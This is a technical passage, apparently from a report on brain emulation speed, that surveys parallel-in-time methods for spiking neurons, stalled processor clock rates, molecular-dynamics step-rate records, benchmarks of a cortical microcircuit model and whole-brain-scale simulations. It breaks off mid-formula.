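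*FidLIF* (He and Wu, 2026) avoids the jumps by replacing the threshold with a steep but smooth curve during the iterations. In a test on a single layer of neurons with known inputs, the voltages after five iterations of Newton's method differed on average by less than 10⁻⁷ from those in a step-by-step run of the same smoothed model. Some spikes still differed from those of the true threshold model. This hardly affected trained networks, whose accuracy on one image-recognition test was 90.99 per cent when run in parallel and 90.69 per cent when run step by step. However, those networks had learned their task with the smoothed neurons, whereas an emulation has to reproduce a brain that already exists.

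Morrill and colleagues kept exact resets. Their program takes a batch of input spikes, such as 128, and uses a scan to compute the neuron's response to all of them as if it never fired. It then finds when the voltage first reaches the threshold, discards everything after that, and restarts from the reset. This was up to 44 times faster than handling one spike at a time. The input spikes must be known in advance, which is easy when they come from a recording or an earlier layer. In a brain emulation, they come from neurons that the machine is simulating at the same time. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each carry one spike a second receives ten inputs per millisecond. If its inputs were known only 0.1 ms ahead, each batch would contain one spike on average, leaving nothing to parallelise.

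Another approach is to change the neuron model. *Parallel Spiking Neurons with High Efficiency and Ability to Learn Long-term Dependencies* (2023) removes the reset after each spike, so the voltage becomes a weighted sum of the inputs and a computer can calculate every timestep at once. This change is acceptable in a network that engineers train from scratch, but it would turn an emulation into a different brain.

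### Whether the trajectory has to be exact

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation behaves in a way the original brain could have. It does not need to reproduce the one trajectory the original would have followed. They note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so no simulation could match a brain spike for spike for long. Brains also work despite a good deal of noise.

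This standard makes the parallel problem easier. Vargas and colleagues stop iterating once every step follows from the one before to within a small tolerance, even if the result has drifted far from the serial solution. They rely on the shadowing lemma, by which, for many chaotic systems, such a trajectory stays close to an exact solution of a slightly different problem. For an emulation, the tolerance could be the size of the noise. An earlier method also lets the starting state shift slightly, which allows it to converge over periods of any length. It needs a good first guess for the whole period, and was not faster than serial computation on the chaotic problems its developers tried.

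Even under the softer standard, each step must follow from the last, including every change to a synapse. A guess for the next second that had the right firing rates but did not follow from the present second would interrupt whatever the person was thinking. Nobody has proved a shadowing result for large spiking networks.

Parareal and Newton's method provably reach the serial answer eventually, and there is a mathematical explanation for why they are slow on smooth chaotic systems. The theory does not give the number of iterations a brain model would need for the error to fall to the level of the model's own noise. Tests on neuron models have covered nerve-membrane equations and networks with known inputs, but not a large recurrent network of spiking neurons.

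Even if the iterations converged quickly, the extra hardware could cancel the speedup. In the 30 m machine with randomly placed neurons, signal delay caps the speed factor at 670×. Computing a window of 1,000 timesteps in ten iterations, each with ten rounds of merging, would need 100 crossings instead of 1,000 and raise the cap to 6,700×. But computing all 1,000 steps at once could take 1,000 copies of the hardware. At the same density, the machine would be ten times as wide, so each crossing would take ten times as long and the cap would fall back to 670×. Each iteration would also recompute the whole window, so every second of brain activity would take at least ten times as much energy.

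## The industrial record: clock rates and the fastest step-by-step simulations

If a computer has to work through timesteps one after another, an emulation speeds up only when each step takes less time. Until about 2005, old programs ran faster on each new processor without any change, because clock rates rose tenfold about every ten years (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, *Breaking the mold*, 2024). Had the trend continued from 3 GHz in 2005, processors in 2026 would run at nearly 400 GHz, but AMD's fastest desktop chips reach 5.7 GHz.

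### Why clock rates stopped rising

A chip uses most of its power charging and discharging wires and transistors. For each circuit that switches once per clock cycle, the power is

C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The smaller transistor switches faster and uses less power, and the saving exactly offsets the larger number of transistors on the chip. This is Dennard scaling. The table shows one generation, in which every length shrinks to 0.7 of its former value, with and without the lower voltage.

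| Quantity, relative to the previous generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 |

The scheme depends on lowering the supply voltage, which stopped falling in the early 2000s. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold it still leaks a little current, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives figures that imply about a hundredfold increase in leakage when the threshold drops by 160 millivolts. The rate of increase depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't help. If the threshold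 can't fall, lowering the supply voltage makes the circuit slower.

Supply voltages had fallen in proportion to feature size since the mid-1990s, staying at roughly 10 volts per micrometre. After the 130 nm generation, at about 1.3 V, they fell slowly if at all. Leakage through the insulating layer inside the transistor had also become a problem. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leakage becomes serious when the layer is less than seven atoms thick.

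Designers had made matters worse by raising clock rates faster than transistors improved. Frequency doubled with each generation, although Dennard's rules allowed only a factor of 1.4. The rest of the increase came largely from dividing each instruction into more and shorter stages, so that less happened in each cycle. Power density rose thirtyfold. In 2004, Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) links the cancellations to a practical ceiling of around 4 GHz.

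### What chips have gained since

As transistors kept shrinking, manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip. The power formula explains why. Two cores at half the clock rate can do as much work per second as one core at the full rate, and the slower clock lets them run at a lower voltage. If the voltage can fall by 30 per cent, the pair uses about half the power. Horowitz and colleagues described this saving as nearly free, provided that the application has enough independent work to keep both cores busy. A chain of dependent steps lacks that independent work, and each step takes twice as long on a half-speed core.

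The chips of 2026 continue the pattern. Mujtaba's *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (2026) reports that AMD's new server processor has up to 256 cores, 203 billion transistors and a clock a little above 5 GHz. Intel lists four extra cores and a faster link between the pieces of silicon in the package for its latest desktop refresh. AMD's desktop clock has not changed since 2022. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* (December 2026) reports conflicting claims from two leakers about whether the next generation will pass 6 GHz, which would be a gain of about 5 per cent.

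The speed of a single thread, or sequence of instructions, has risen more than the clock rate because processors now complete more instructions per cycle. They find instructions that don't depend on one another and run them together, which is a small-scale form of parallelism with the same weakness. *SPEC CPU* (2026), which describes the industry's standard benchmark, reports integer tests in which a processor completed between 1.9 and 4.4 instructions per cycle. In one file-compression test, the processor lost 55 per cent of its capacity waiting for data or for a free arithmetic unit. Even the suite's "speed" tests, which time a single job, now run on 128 threads.

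Suppose that one timestep of a brain model contains 1,000 instructions that must run in sequence and, optimistically, that a 5.7 GHz core completes four of them per cycle. The step then takes 44 ns, which caps a model with 0.1 ms steps at about 2,300× real time, whether it runs on one core or 256.

### Molecular dynamics as a test case

Molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, has faced the same difficulty for sixty years. The program calculates the force on every atom from the current positions, moves all the atoms slightly, and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds, so simulating one millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps. Chemists and materials scientists want to simulate milliseconds because proteins fold and atoms in metals rearrange on such timescales, and some have had chips built for the purpose.

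Perez and colleagues compiled the highest step rates in the literature since 1964. The table below lists some of them, and its last column gives the speed factor of a brain model that ran at the same rate with 0.1 ms steps.

| Machine | Year | Atoms | Steps per second | Equivalent speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1964 | 250 | 0.025 | 0.0000025× |
| 512 Opteron processors | 2006 | 24,000 | 714 | 0.07× |
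| Anton 1, 512 chips | 2007 | 24,000 | 87,500 | 9× |
| Anton 2, 512 chips | 2014 | 24,000 | 404,000 | 40× |
| One GTX 1080 graphics processor | 2017 | 512 | 35,400 | 3.5× |
| Anton 3, 64 chips | 2021 | 24,000 | 980,000 | 98× |
| Cerebras WSE-2, one wafer | 2024 | 800,000 | 704,000 | 70× |
| Cerebras WSE-2, one wafer | 2024 | 200,000 | 1,144,000 | 114× |

Until 2005, the speed records for step-by-step simulations rose with processor clock rates. After about 2010, ordinary hardware stalled at 10,000 to 100,000 steps a second, even for tiny systems, because processors had to exchange data at every step and networks had not sped up as much as chips. Supercomputers continued to simulate more atoms, up to a trillion, but the simulations covered no more time than before.

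The Anton machines, from the private lab D. E. Shaw Research, avoided the stall by using chips built almost solely for molecular simulation. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) describes hard-wired circuits that calculate the force between two atoms, with programmable cores beside them and direct links between chips. Clock rate explains only part of the gain. The day after the first Anton 3 chips arrived, the team ran a protein simulation at 250 MHz, and it was already faster than on Anton 2, which runs at 1.65 GHz. The 64 chips in the Anton 3 record contain about 20 times as many transistors as the 512 in the Anton 1 record, but achieved only 11 times the step rate.

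Cerebras, a maker of AI hardware, took a more general approach. It makes a single 46,225 mm² chip from a silicon wafer that manufacturers would normally cut into hundreds. The WSE-2 has 850,000 small programmable cores in a grid. Each core reads its own 48 kilobytes of memory in one cycle, and a message reaches the next core in one more, without an operating system or message-passing software. In *Breaking the Molecular Dynamics Timescale Barrier Using a Wafer-Scale System* (2024), researchers from Cerebras and three US national laboratories gave each atom its own core and ran 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Later versions raised the ratio to 457, according to insideHPC's *Sandia* (2024), and then to 748, according to AIwire's *Cerebras Sets New Record in Molecular Dynamics at 1.1M Simulations per Second* (2024). All three ratios imply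 that Frontier ran only about 1,500 steps per second.

At the record rate a step takes 743 clock cycles, so the wafer runs at about 0.85 GHz, less than a sixth of the clock rate of a fast desktop chip. It reaches the record rate despite this slow clock because it spends very little time waiting. Frontier could update about a hundred times as many atoms per second as the wafer if its measured performance scaled up perfectly to the full machine.

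The record run also shows strong scaling giving out. Perez and colleagues spread the work for each tantalum atom over several cores, which meant simulating fewer atoms:

| Cores per atom | Atoms | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 912,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 1,144,000 |
| 6 | 133,333 | 1,060,000 |

Four times the hardware per atom bought 63 per cent more speed, and six times bought less than that.

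AIwire, drawing on the company's announcement, reports that the wafer uses 7 per cent of Anton 3's power, but that comparison is with a 512-chip Anton drawing 400 kW. At the 360 W per chip that Adams and colleagues list, the 64 chips that reached 980,000 steps a second would draw about 23 kW, the same as the WSE-2. The machines also solve different problems, since Anton's protein models include long-range electrical forces, whereas the wafer's metal models need two rounds of messages per step. It's fair to call the two machines level in speed, at around a million steps a second.

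Newer hardware has added capacity more than speed. According to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), the WSE-3 has 900,000 cores with the same 48 kilobytes each, so it can hold slightly more atoms at one core per atom. On a single graphics card, *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) simulated 15.1 million atoms at about nine steps a second, or 142 million atom-steps per second. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) found that four graphics processors could hold four times as many atoms as one, but that for small systems a single device on an Intel machine was faster than several.

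### Atoms have neighbours, neurons have addresses

At a million steps per second, a brain model with 0.1 ms steps would run at 100× real time, if its steps were as easy to compute as those of a metal simulation. A small brain model has fewer interactions per step. The 200,000 tantalum atoms each interact with 14 neighbours, which gives 2.8 million interactions per step, counting each pair twice. Senk and colleagues report 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten simulated seconds of the cortical microcircuit, or about 96,000 per 0.1 ms step. The metal simulation also has to communicate every atom's position at every step, whereas a brain model only has to communicate a neuron's output when it fires.

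Spikes may have to travel farther across the wafer than atomic positions do. An atom's position matters only to nearby cores, because the forces in these models drop to zero within a few atomic spacings. Each spike in the microcircuit goes to about 3,900 neurons, which can be anywhere in the network. Crossing the whole WSE-2 takes 1,744 cycles, according to *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026), which is more than twice as long as an entire step of the tantalum simulation. At 0.85 GHz, that is about 2 µs. If a brain model filled the wafer and had to deliver spikes across it within every 0.1 ms of biological time, it could not run faster than 49 times real time, even if computing took no time at all.

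Packing the model into fewer cores would raise the ceiling to 270×, again without counting time for computing. At four bytes per synapse, the microcircuit's 300 million synapses would fit into the memory of 25,000 cores, a square patch about 158 cores wide, and a message would take about 316 cycles to cross it from corner to corner. But the synapses would fill all the memory in the patch, and each core would have to update three neurons and look up the synapses for every incoming spike. The fastest microcircuit simulation so far runs at 22.7× real time and completes 227,000 steps a second, a fifth of the molecular dynamics record.

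The simulation also slows down when each atom interacts with more neighbours. Tungsten atoms in the same study interact with 59 neighbours instead of 14, and with one core per atom the step rate fell from 700,000 to 314,000 per second.

Anton does have to compute long-range forces, because the electrical force between two atoms weakens with the square of the distance while the number of atoms within reach grows with the cube. It calculates the nearby forces pair by pair and handles the distant ones separately, updating them only every few steps. This works because the combined force from many distant atoms is smooth and changes slowly. A brain emulation can't average distant spikes this way, because a spike from the far side of the brain can push a neuron over its threshold just as well as one from a nearby neuron.

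A brain-like layout would allow more time for spikes to reach distant neurons. Neurons also stay in place, whereas in molecular dynamics the wafer has to reassign atoms to cores as they drift. Size is a bigger obstacle, because at four bytes per synapse a human brain would fill the memory of about 14,000 WSE-3 wafers. Perez and colleagues expect clusters of wafers to run molecular dynamics at roughly the same step rate as a single wafer, but that forecast comes from preliminary modelling of a problem in which most messages go to neighbouring cores.

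### How much weight the trend can bear

The flat clock rates since 2005 reflect what silicon transistors can do at a price buyers will pay. Higher speeds were possible but took more energy. For a 90 nm circuit, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small increase in speed took about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 V as at 0.55 V. Most customers preferred more cores. Someone who wanted one very fast mind might choose higher speed instead, but would still have to remove the heat. We can also infer little from the trend about devices that switch faster than silicon, such as superconducting circuits, which have their own limits.

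Molecular dynamics shows why it is risky to extrapolate from a plateau. The step rates of programmable machines from 2010 to 2023 would have suggested a 2024 record of tens of thousands of steps a second, but the wafer ran 30 times faster than that. The gain came from a new arrangement of memory and wires, using ordinary components. Nobody has yet put comparable effort into an arrangement for brains, and a designer who did could plausibly reach step rates like Anton's for a small network.

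Much larger gains would be harder to get this way, because removing waits helps only while there are waits left to remove. The step rate grew by about 19 per cent a year from Anton 1 to Anton 3, and at that pace another factor of 100 would take 27 years. The number of clock cycles available per step is a firmer guide than the growth rate. On a chip with the WSE-2's clock rate, a brain model with 0.1 ms steps would have 850 cycles per step at 100 times real time, which is close to what the tantalum simulation uses. It would have 85 at 1,000 times real time and less than one at 100,000 times.

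## Benchmark measurements on one small piece of cortex

Many groups have run the cortical microcircuit model on very different machines, so the machines' speeds are easy to compare. When Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published it in 2014, computers took several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. In October 2026 the fastest digital machine took 44 milliseconds.

Senk and colleagues describe how laboratories took up the model independently, without planning a benchmark, and realized only later that they had been competing. Kurth and colleagues explain that the model suits this purpose because it is the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance, about one in ten, that any two neurons connect. Larger networks have sparser connections, which makes them easier to simulate for their size.

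### What the groups compare

The model has four layers, each with one population of excitatory neurons, which make their targets more likely to fire, and one of inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. All are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, connected at random with probabilities that depend on which populations the two neurons belong to. On average a neuron fires about three times a second. Some research groups imitate input from the rest of the brain with random spikes. Others use a constant current, which takes less computing and produces similar activity. Researchers start timing only after the machine has built the network, and usually after the activity has settled.

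Tiny rounding differences soon change individual spikes, so groups compare a simulation's statistics with those of a reference run on NEST: how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how closely pairs of neurons fire together. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, counted 222.5 million spikes in 15 minutes of biological time on their own machine and 221.5 million in NEST. These counts differ by 0.46 per cent, while those from two differently initialised networks on the same machine can differ by more than 1 per cent.

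This check is good enough for comparing machines but too loose for an emulation. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which replacing the model's varied synapse strengths with their averages did not change the correlations between neurons. A simulation could have the wrong strength at nearly every synapse and still pass that part of the check. In an emulation, such errors could erase what the person had learned.

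### Results from 2018 to 2026

The table lists speed factors and the energy per synaptic event, the energy a machine uses to deliver one spike across one synapse. A nanojoule (nJ) is a billionth of a joule. FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | Speed factor | Energy per synaptic event | What the power figure covers |
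|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05× | 4,400 nJ | Whole system, including cooling fans |
| 2018 | 24 Intel processors | 0.41× | 9,940 nJ | Compute nodes |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 graphics processor | 0.54× | 470 nJ | Whole computer, partly estimated |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1× | 600 nJ | Whole system, including cooling fans |
| 2021 | Nvidia Titan RTX graphics processor | 1.4× | – | – |
| 2022 | 2 AMD processors | 1.5× | 330 nJ | Compute node |
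| 2022 | 4 AMD processors | 1.9× | 480 nJ | Compute nodes |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 305 FPGAs | 4.1× | 284 nJ | Not specified |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics processor | 3.7× | 74 nJ | Workstation |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20.4× | 48 nJ | FPGA boards |
| 2024 | One Agilex 7 FPGA | 1.3× | 21 nJ | Not specified |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore processors | 22.7× | 13 nJ | The processors alone |

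The first benchmark of SpiNNaker, a machine built from many low-power ARM processor cores, understated how fast it could simulate the microcircuit. Its designers meant it to run in real time with timesteps of 1 ms, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 ms, and in 2018 SpiNNaker simulated it 20 times slower than real time. A year later, the same kind of chip ran it in real time for 12 hours, finishing every step in 0.1 ms. The team used twice as many boards, but most of the gain came from software. They spread the processing of spikes over more cores and chose starting voltages that avoided a burst of firing in the first step.

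Conventional processors and graphics processors improved as well, though Senk and colleagues could not separate the effects of better chips and better software. The large jumps came from FPGAs. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues, 2022) reports a speed of 4.06× on the INC-3000, a prototype IBM built for AI research. A year later neuroAIx was five times faster with about a ninth as many FPGAs. But the two-card FPGA machine in *NeuroRing* runs the full circuit at only 1.2×.

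Schöfmann and colleagues hold the current record, using AI processors made by Graphcore. Each processor has 1,472 cores, and each core can read any address in its own 624 kilobytes of memory in six clock cycles. Four processors hold the whole circuit, so slower external memory never delays the simulation. It simulates a day of activity in about an hour. This is only 11 per cent faster than neuroAIx, but programmers can change the neuron model in seconds, whereas changing an FPGA design often requires generating new circuits.

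### Reading the energy figures

The power figures cover different parts of each machine, so small differences in energy mean little. Graphcore's 13 nJ leaves out the host computer, while neuroAIx's 48 nJ includes external memory and other parts of each board. The FPGAs use less than half of the boards' power, so counting only the chips in both machines would reduce the gap from a factor of 3.6 to less than two. Estimates can also be far off. Kauth and colleagues put the INC-3000 at 783 nJ by assuming 10 W per node, but Senk and colleagues later gave 284 nJ.

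Between 2018 and 2023, run times and energy per event fell by about a factor of 100. The two are related because computers draw a lot of power even when idle. A neuroAIx board uses almost as much power idle as it does simulating, so finishing in half the time takes roughly half the energy. A faster run can still use more energy if it needs more hardware. When Kurth and colleagues went from two AMD processors to four, the simulation ran 26 per cent faster but used 45 per cent more energy per event.

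The brain uses an estimated 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per synaptic event. Even the Graphcore figure is at least 17,000 times higher.

### Which phase takes the time

NEST's developers call the four phases of a simulation cycle update, collocate, communicate and deliver. On the Graphcore machine, update is the shortest phase because integrate-and-fire neurons need little arithmetic.

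Delivery takes the longest. The memory slots for a spike's roughly 3,880 targets are scattered, so a core cannot process several at once with a single instruction. The load is also uneven. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the machine's 35,328 threads handle an average of 2.7 active synapses each per step, while the busiest handles about 18 and all the others have to wait for it. A whole step takes 4.4 µs, or about 8,100 clock cycles.

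Memory also slows conventional processors. Kurth and colleagues ran the circuit on 64 of a computer's 128 cores, first packed together and then spread out so that fewer cores shared a cache. Spreading them out cut cache misses from 43 to 25 per cent of requests, and the simulation ran faster. It ran faster still on all 128 cores.

On the INC-3000, communication takes most of the time. At the end of each step, every node reports to a master node in the middle of the machine, which tells them all to continue once it has received the last report. This round trip takes 18 µs of the average 24.6 µs step. Even if computation took no time, the speed would rise only from 4.06× to 5.6× real time.

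neuroAIx avoids the central master. Each board waits only for the boards directly linked to it, and those links join it to every other board in its row and column, so a spike reaches any board in at most two hops. Kauth and colleagues measured the remaining delays with artificial networks whose neurons never fire. On one board with ten neurons, a step took 755 ns. Adding a second board, and with it one exchange of messages, added 794 ns. On 25 boards, where messages need two hops, communication added 2,144 ns.

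### Where more hardware stops helping

Those delays limit neuroAIx's speed largely regardless of the number of neurons. It ran at 33.8× with 77 neurons spread over all 35 boards, and at 20.4× with the full circuit, which has a thousand times as many. A 77-neuron version on a single board, which needs no messages to other boards, reached 124×. Larger networks soon fill one board's capacity, however, and then run faster on several. Kauth and colleagues found that speed rose with the number of boards, but much less than proportionally.

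Splitting the network across boards also makes memory access less efficient. With 35 boards, a neuron has on average only about 110 targets on each board. Every incoming spike makes each board fetch a short list of synapses, and the wait before the first byte arrives is the same whatever the list's length. In tests on one board, reading long lists used at least 90 per cent of the available memory bandwidth, while reading short lists used far less.

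Doubling the number of processors in the Graphcore machine from four to eight cut its speed from 22.7× real time to at most 15.6×. The circuit needs so little computing that the longer communication paths slowed it more than the smaller load on each core sped it up. Four is the fewest processors that can hold the circuit, so processors with more memory might run it faster with fewer chips.

On graphics processors, the simulator GeNN is limited to about 10× real time because each time step requires four kernel launches, which take a fixed amount of time. Its best result, on a newer chip, is 3.7× real time, or 27 µs per step. If launches take as long on that chip, they account for more than a third of each step.

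The clearest case of strong scaling failing comes from Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time cortical simulations*. They simulated ten seconds of activity in a different network of 20,480 neurons, with about 1,125 synapses per neuron, on a cluster of Intel processors. Each process, a copy of the program that handled a share of the neurons, exchanged spikes with the others every 1 ms of biological time.

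| Processes | Time for 10 s of activity | Speed factor | Share of time in communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5 s | 0.32× | 0.6% |
| 32 | 9.15 s | 1.1× | 23% |
| 256 | 237 s | 0.04× | 92% |

With 256 processes the simulation took 26 times as long as with 32. Every process had to communicate with every other, so the number of messages grew with the square of the number of processes. Each neuron fired about three times per second on average, so the whole network produced only about 66 spikes per exchange, but delivering them took up to 65,000 messages. Larger networks scaled better because each process had more to compute. A network of 1.28 million neurons ran nearly eight times faster on 256 processes than on four, though still 56 times slower than real time.

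Clusters that included ARM processors showed the same pattern. In a separate energy test, four ARM cores used about a third as much energy as four Intel cores but took five times as long. The energy figures exclude the power the computers drew when idle, which was 564 W for the Intel servers. On 64 Intel cores, the run took 32 seconds over InfiniBand and 69 seconds over ordinary Ethernet, although the messages were far too small to use all the bandwidth of either network. The server run that used the least energy used eight cores and no network.

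### Larger and more realistic models

The microcircuit is about a millionth the size of a human brain and has only point neurons. None of the benchmark runs included plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning. Each of these simplifications affects speed differently.

More complex neuron models may add little to the run time when other phases take up most of it. Heittmann and colleagues estimated that the INC-3000 would slow down by only about 7 per cent with richer models such as Izhikevich neurons. Its long synchronisation delay hides the extra arithmetic, so the same change could slow a faster machine more. These richer models are still point neurons, without compartments.

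Plasticity rules out one way to save memory. Instead of storing individual synapses, the INC-3000 recreates them from random-number seeds whenever a spike arrives, which shrinks the description of the network sevenfold. Kauth and colleagues rejected this approach because it cannot represent changing synapses or the wiring of a particular piece of tissue, and an emulation needs both. neuroAIx and the Graphcore machine store every synapse, which takes about 2.1 gigabytes, but no synapse changed during their record runs. A learning network would also have to calculate new strengths and write them back to memory. Senk and colleagues expect plasticity and more detailed neurons to make simulations slower than the benchmark suggests.

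The evidence on whether these speeds hold for larger networks is mixed. When Kauth and colleagues increased neuroAIx from 8 to 30 boards, with 1,929 neurons on each, the speed stayed close to 20×, with a slight downward trend. But the machine sends every spike to every board, so each board's traffic grows with the whole network. Kauth and colleagues do not expect this method to work for very large networks. The Graphcore machine is short of memory for larger networks, and the next standard models have at least ten times as many neurons.

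### Whether 100× is within reach

Senk and colleagues think present semiconductor technology can reach the neuroscientists' target of 100× for the microcircuit. They base the estimate on how speed has risen as transistors have shrunk.

Chipmakers label each manufacturing process with a length in nanometres. Halving that length ideally fits four times as many transistors into the same area. If the software can use them all and the chip's power stays the same, the simulation should run four times faster. The results for conventional and graphics processors from 2018 to 2023 fit this rule well. Senk and colleagues extrapolate the trend and doubt that such chips will reach even 10× without much better algorithms.

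Special-purpose machines perform better than general-purpose ones of the same age. neuroAIx reached 20× with 28 nm chips, so by the same rule 100× would need a process of about 12.5 nm, much less advanced than the 5 nm process of the RTX 4090. Energy per synaptic event would fall to about 10 nJ.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors. At 100× real time, each step must finish in 1 µs, but neuroAIx takes about 3 µs per step even with almost no neurons to compute, and most of that is communication. A single message between two boards takes about 0.8 µs, and even a message over modern InfiniBand would take half the available time. The Graphcore result also falls short of the rule, which would predict well over 100× because the chip's transistors are much smaller than those in neuroAIx. However, Graphcore designed the chip for machine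 learning, not for spikes.

Senk and colleagues acknowledge that the communication network is critical, and the group behind neuroAIx had already proposed a network for running at 100× real time in its 2020 design study. Kauth and colleagues found that the delay on each link depended largely on the frequency of its transceivers, the circuits that send and receive data. Newer FPGAs have transceivers up to eight times faster, so the delay could be shortened. Kauth and colleagues also learned to be careful with such projections, because their software model of neuroAIx predicted speeds far from the real ones when they based it on data sheets, and became accurate only after they adjusted it to match measurements.

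The single-board test is more direct evidence that 100× is possible, because it completed each step in 0.8 µs on 28 nm hardware, including the memory lookups for its few spikes. The remaining problem is to fit a thousand times as many neurons into a machine with delays nearly as short. A speed of 100× is 4.4 times the current record. A chip with enough fast memory for the whole circuit could avoid the messages between chips, which now take up much of each step.

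## Measurements from simulations at the scale of whole brains

The fastest machines run the cortical microcircuit more than 20 times faster than real time. Much larger networks take from about ten seconds to almost two hours to simulate one second of activity.

### The largest runs

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. They used brain scans of one of the researchers to set the number of neurons in each region and the connections between regions. One second of activity took 65 s to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 s at 15 times and 118.8 s at 30 times. The slowdown was therefore about 120 only at the highest firing rate. Extrapolating to no firing gives about 50 s, so most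 of the computing time at the lowest rate was probably spent on work that does not depend on spikes.

The model is much simpler than an emulation would be. Its leaky integrate-and-fire neurons advance in timesteps of 1 ms, average at most about 1,000 synapses each, and do not learn. The model also has no synaptic delays. Timesteps of 0.1 ms would require ten times as many steps, and if each step took as long as before, the simulation would run 650 times slower than real time even at the lowest firing rate.

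*CerebroSim* describes a network with the same number of neurons and twice as many synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes, or separate computers, of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model includes synaptic delays but no learning. The paper reports about 2,900 s of computing but not how much brain activity was simulated in that time, so nobody can work out a speed factor.

The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that favored detail over size. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and included 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron has many compartments, and the model tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in each one, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain*. The run used 145,728 nodes, or one for every 62 neurons,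 whereas CerebroSim put 4.7 million point neurons on each node.

European groups have concentrated on fitting cortex-sized networks into graphics processors. Villamar, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU*, used all 12,000 graphics processors of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy for a network of 3.37 billion neurons. They reported that the machine built the network in about half a second, but gave no simulation speed. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran networks of up to 230 million neurons on 1,024 processors. From memory use, they projected that the German exascale machine JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex has. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports this projection as something the team has shown.

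The table also includes some smaller or older runs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists the run on Japan's K computer, and JARA's *Ready for Exascale* describes the run on JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture for Heterogeneous and Distributed Neural Simulation* (Li, 2026) reports a test of how large a network a modest cluster could hold. All the models except the mouse cortex use point neurons.

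| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per biological second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer | 1.86 billion | – | K computer | 2,482 |
| JUQUEEN | 0.52 billion | 5.8 trillion | JUQUEEN | 312 |
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65–119 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | – |
| Random network, Villamar and colleagues | 3.37 billion | 38 trillion | 12,000 graphics processors | – |
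| Macaque visual cortex, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 15 |
| Human brain, *CerebroSim* | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | – |
| Synthetic network, Li | 860 million | 860 billion | 30 computers, 240 cores | 6,670 |

### How speed changes as the network grows

*Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) reports a weak-scaling test of NEST on a simplified model of the macaque visual cortex, with one node and 130,000 neurons for each brain area. As the model grew from 16 areas to 128, the time needed to simulate one biological second rose from 9.4 to 22.7 s.

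| Software | Growth of network and machine | Increase in run time |
|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim | 128-fold, to 18,432 nodes | 1.1-fold |
| NEST | 8-fold, to 128 nodes | 2.4-fold |
| Li's brian2-atlas | 10-fold, to 30 computers | 2.8-fold |

CerebroSim's weak scaling looks the best because each node has so many neurons to compute that most messages arrive before it finishes. A node with less work would finish sooner and then have to wait for the messages, so good weak scaling is not evidence of speed.

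### Delivering spikes to scattered synapses

NEST stores all the synapses of a receiving neuron on the thread that simulates that neuron, and sorts them by sending neuron. If a sending neuron has hundreds of synapses on one thread, the processor reads them one after another, which is fast.

Pronold and colleagues worked out why this advantage disappears in large networks. If a network has N neurons and each thread stores S synapses, those synapses come from about

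N × (1 − e^(−S/N))

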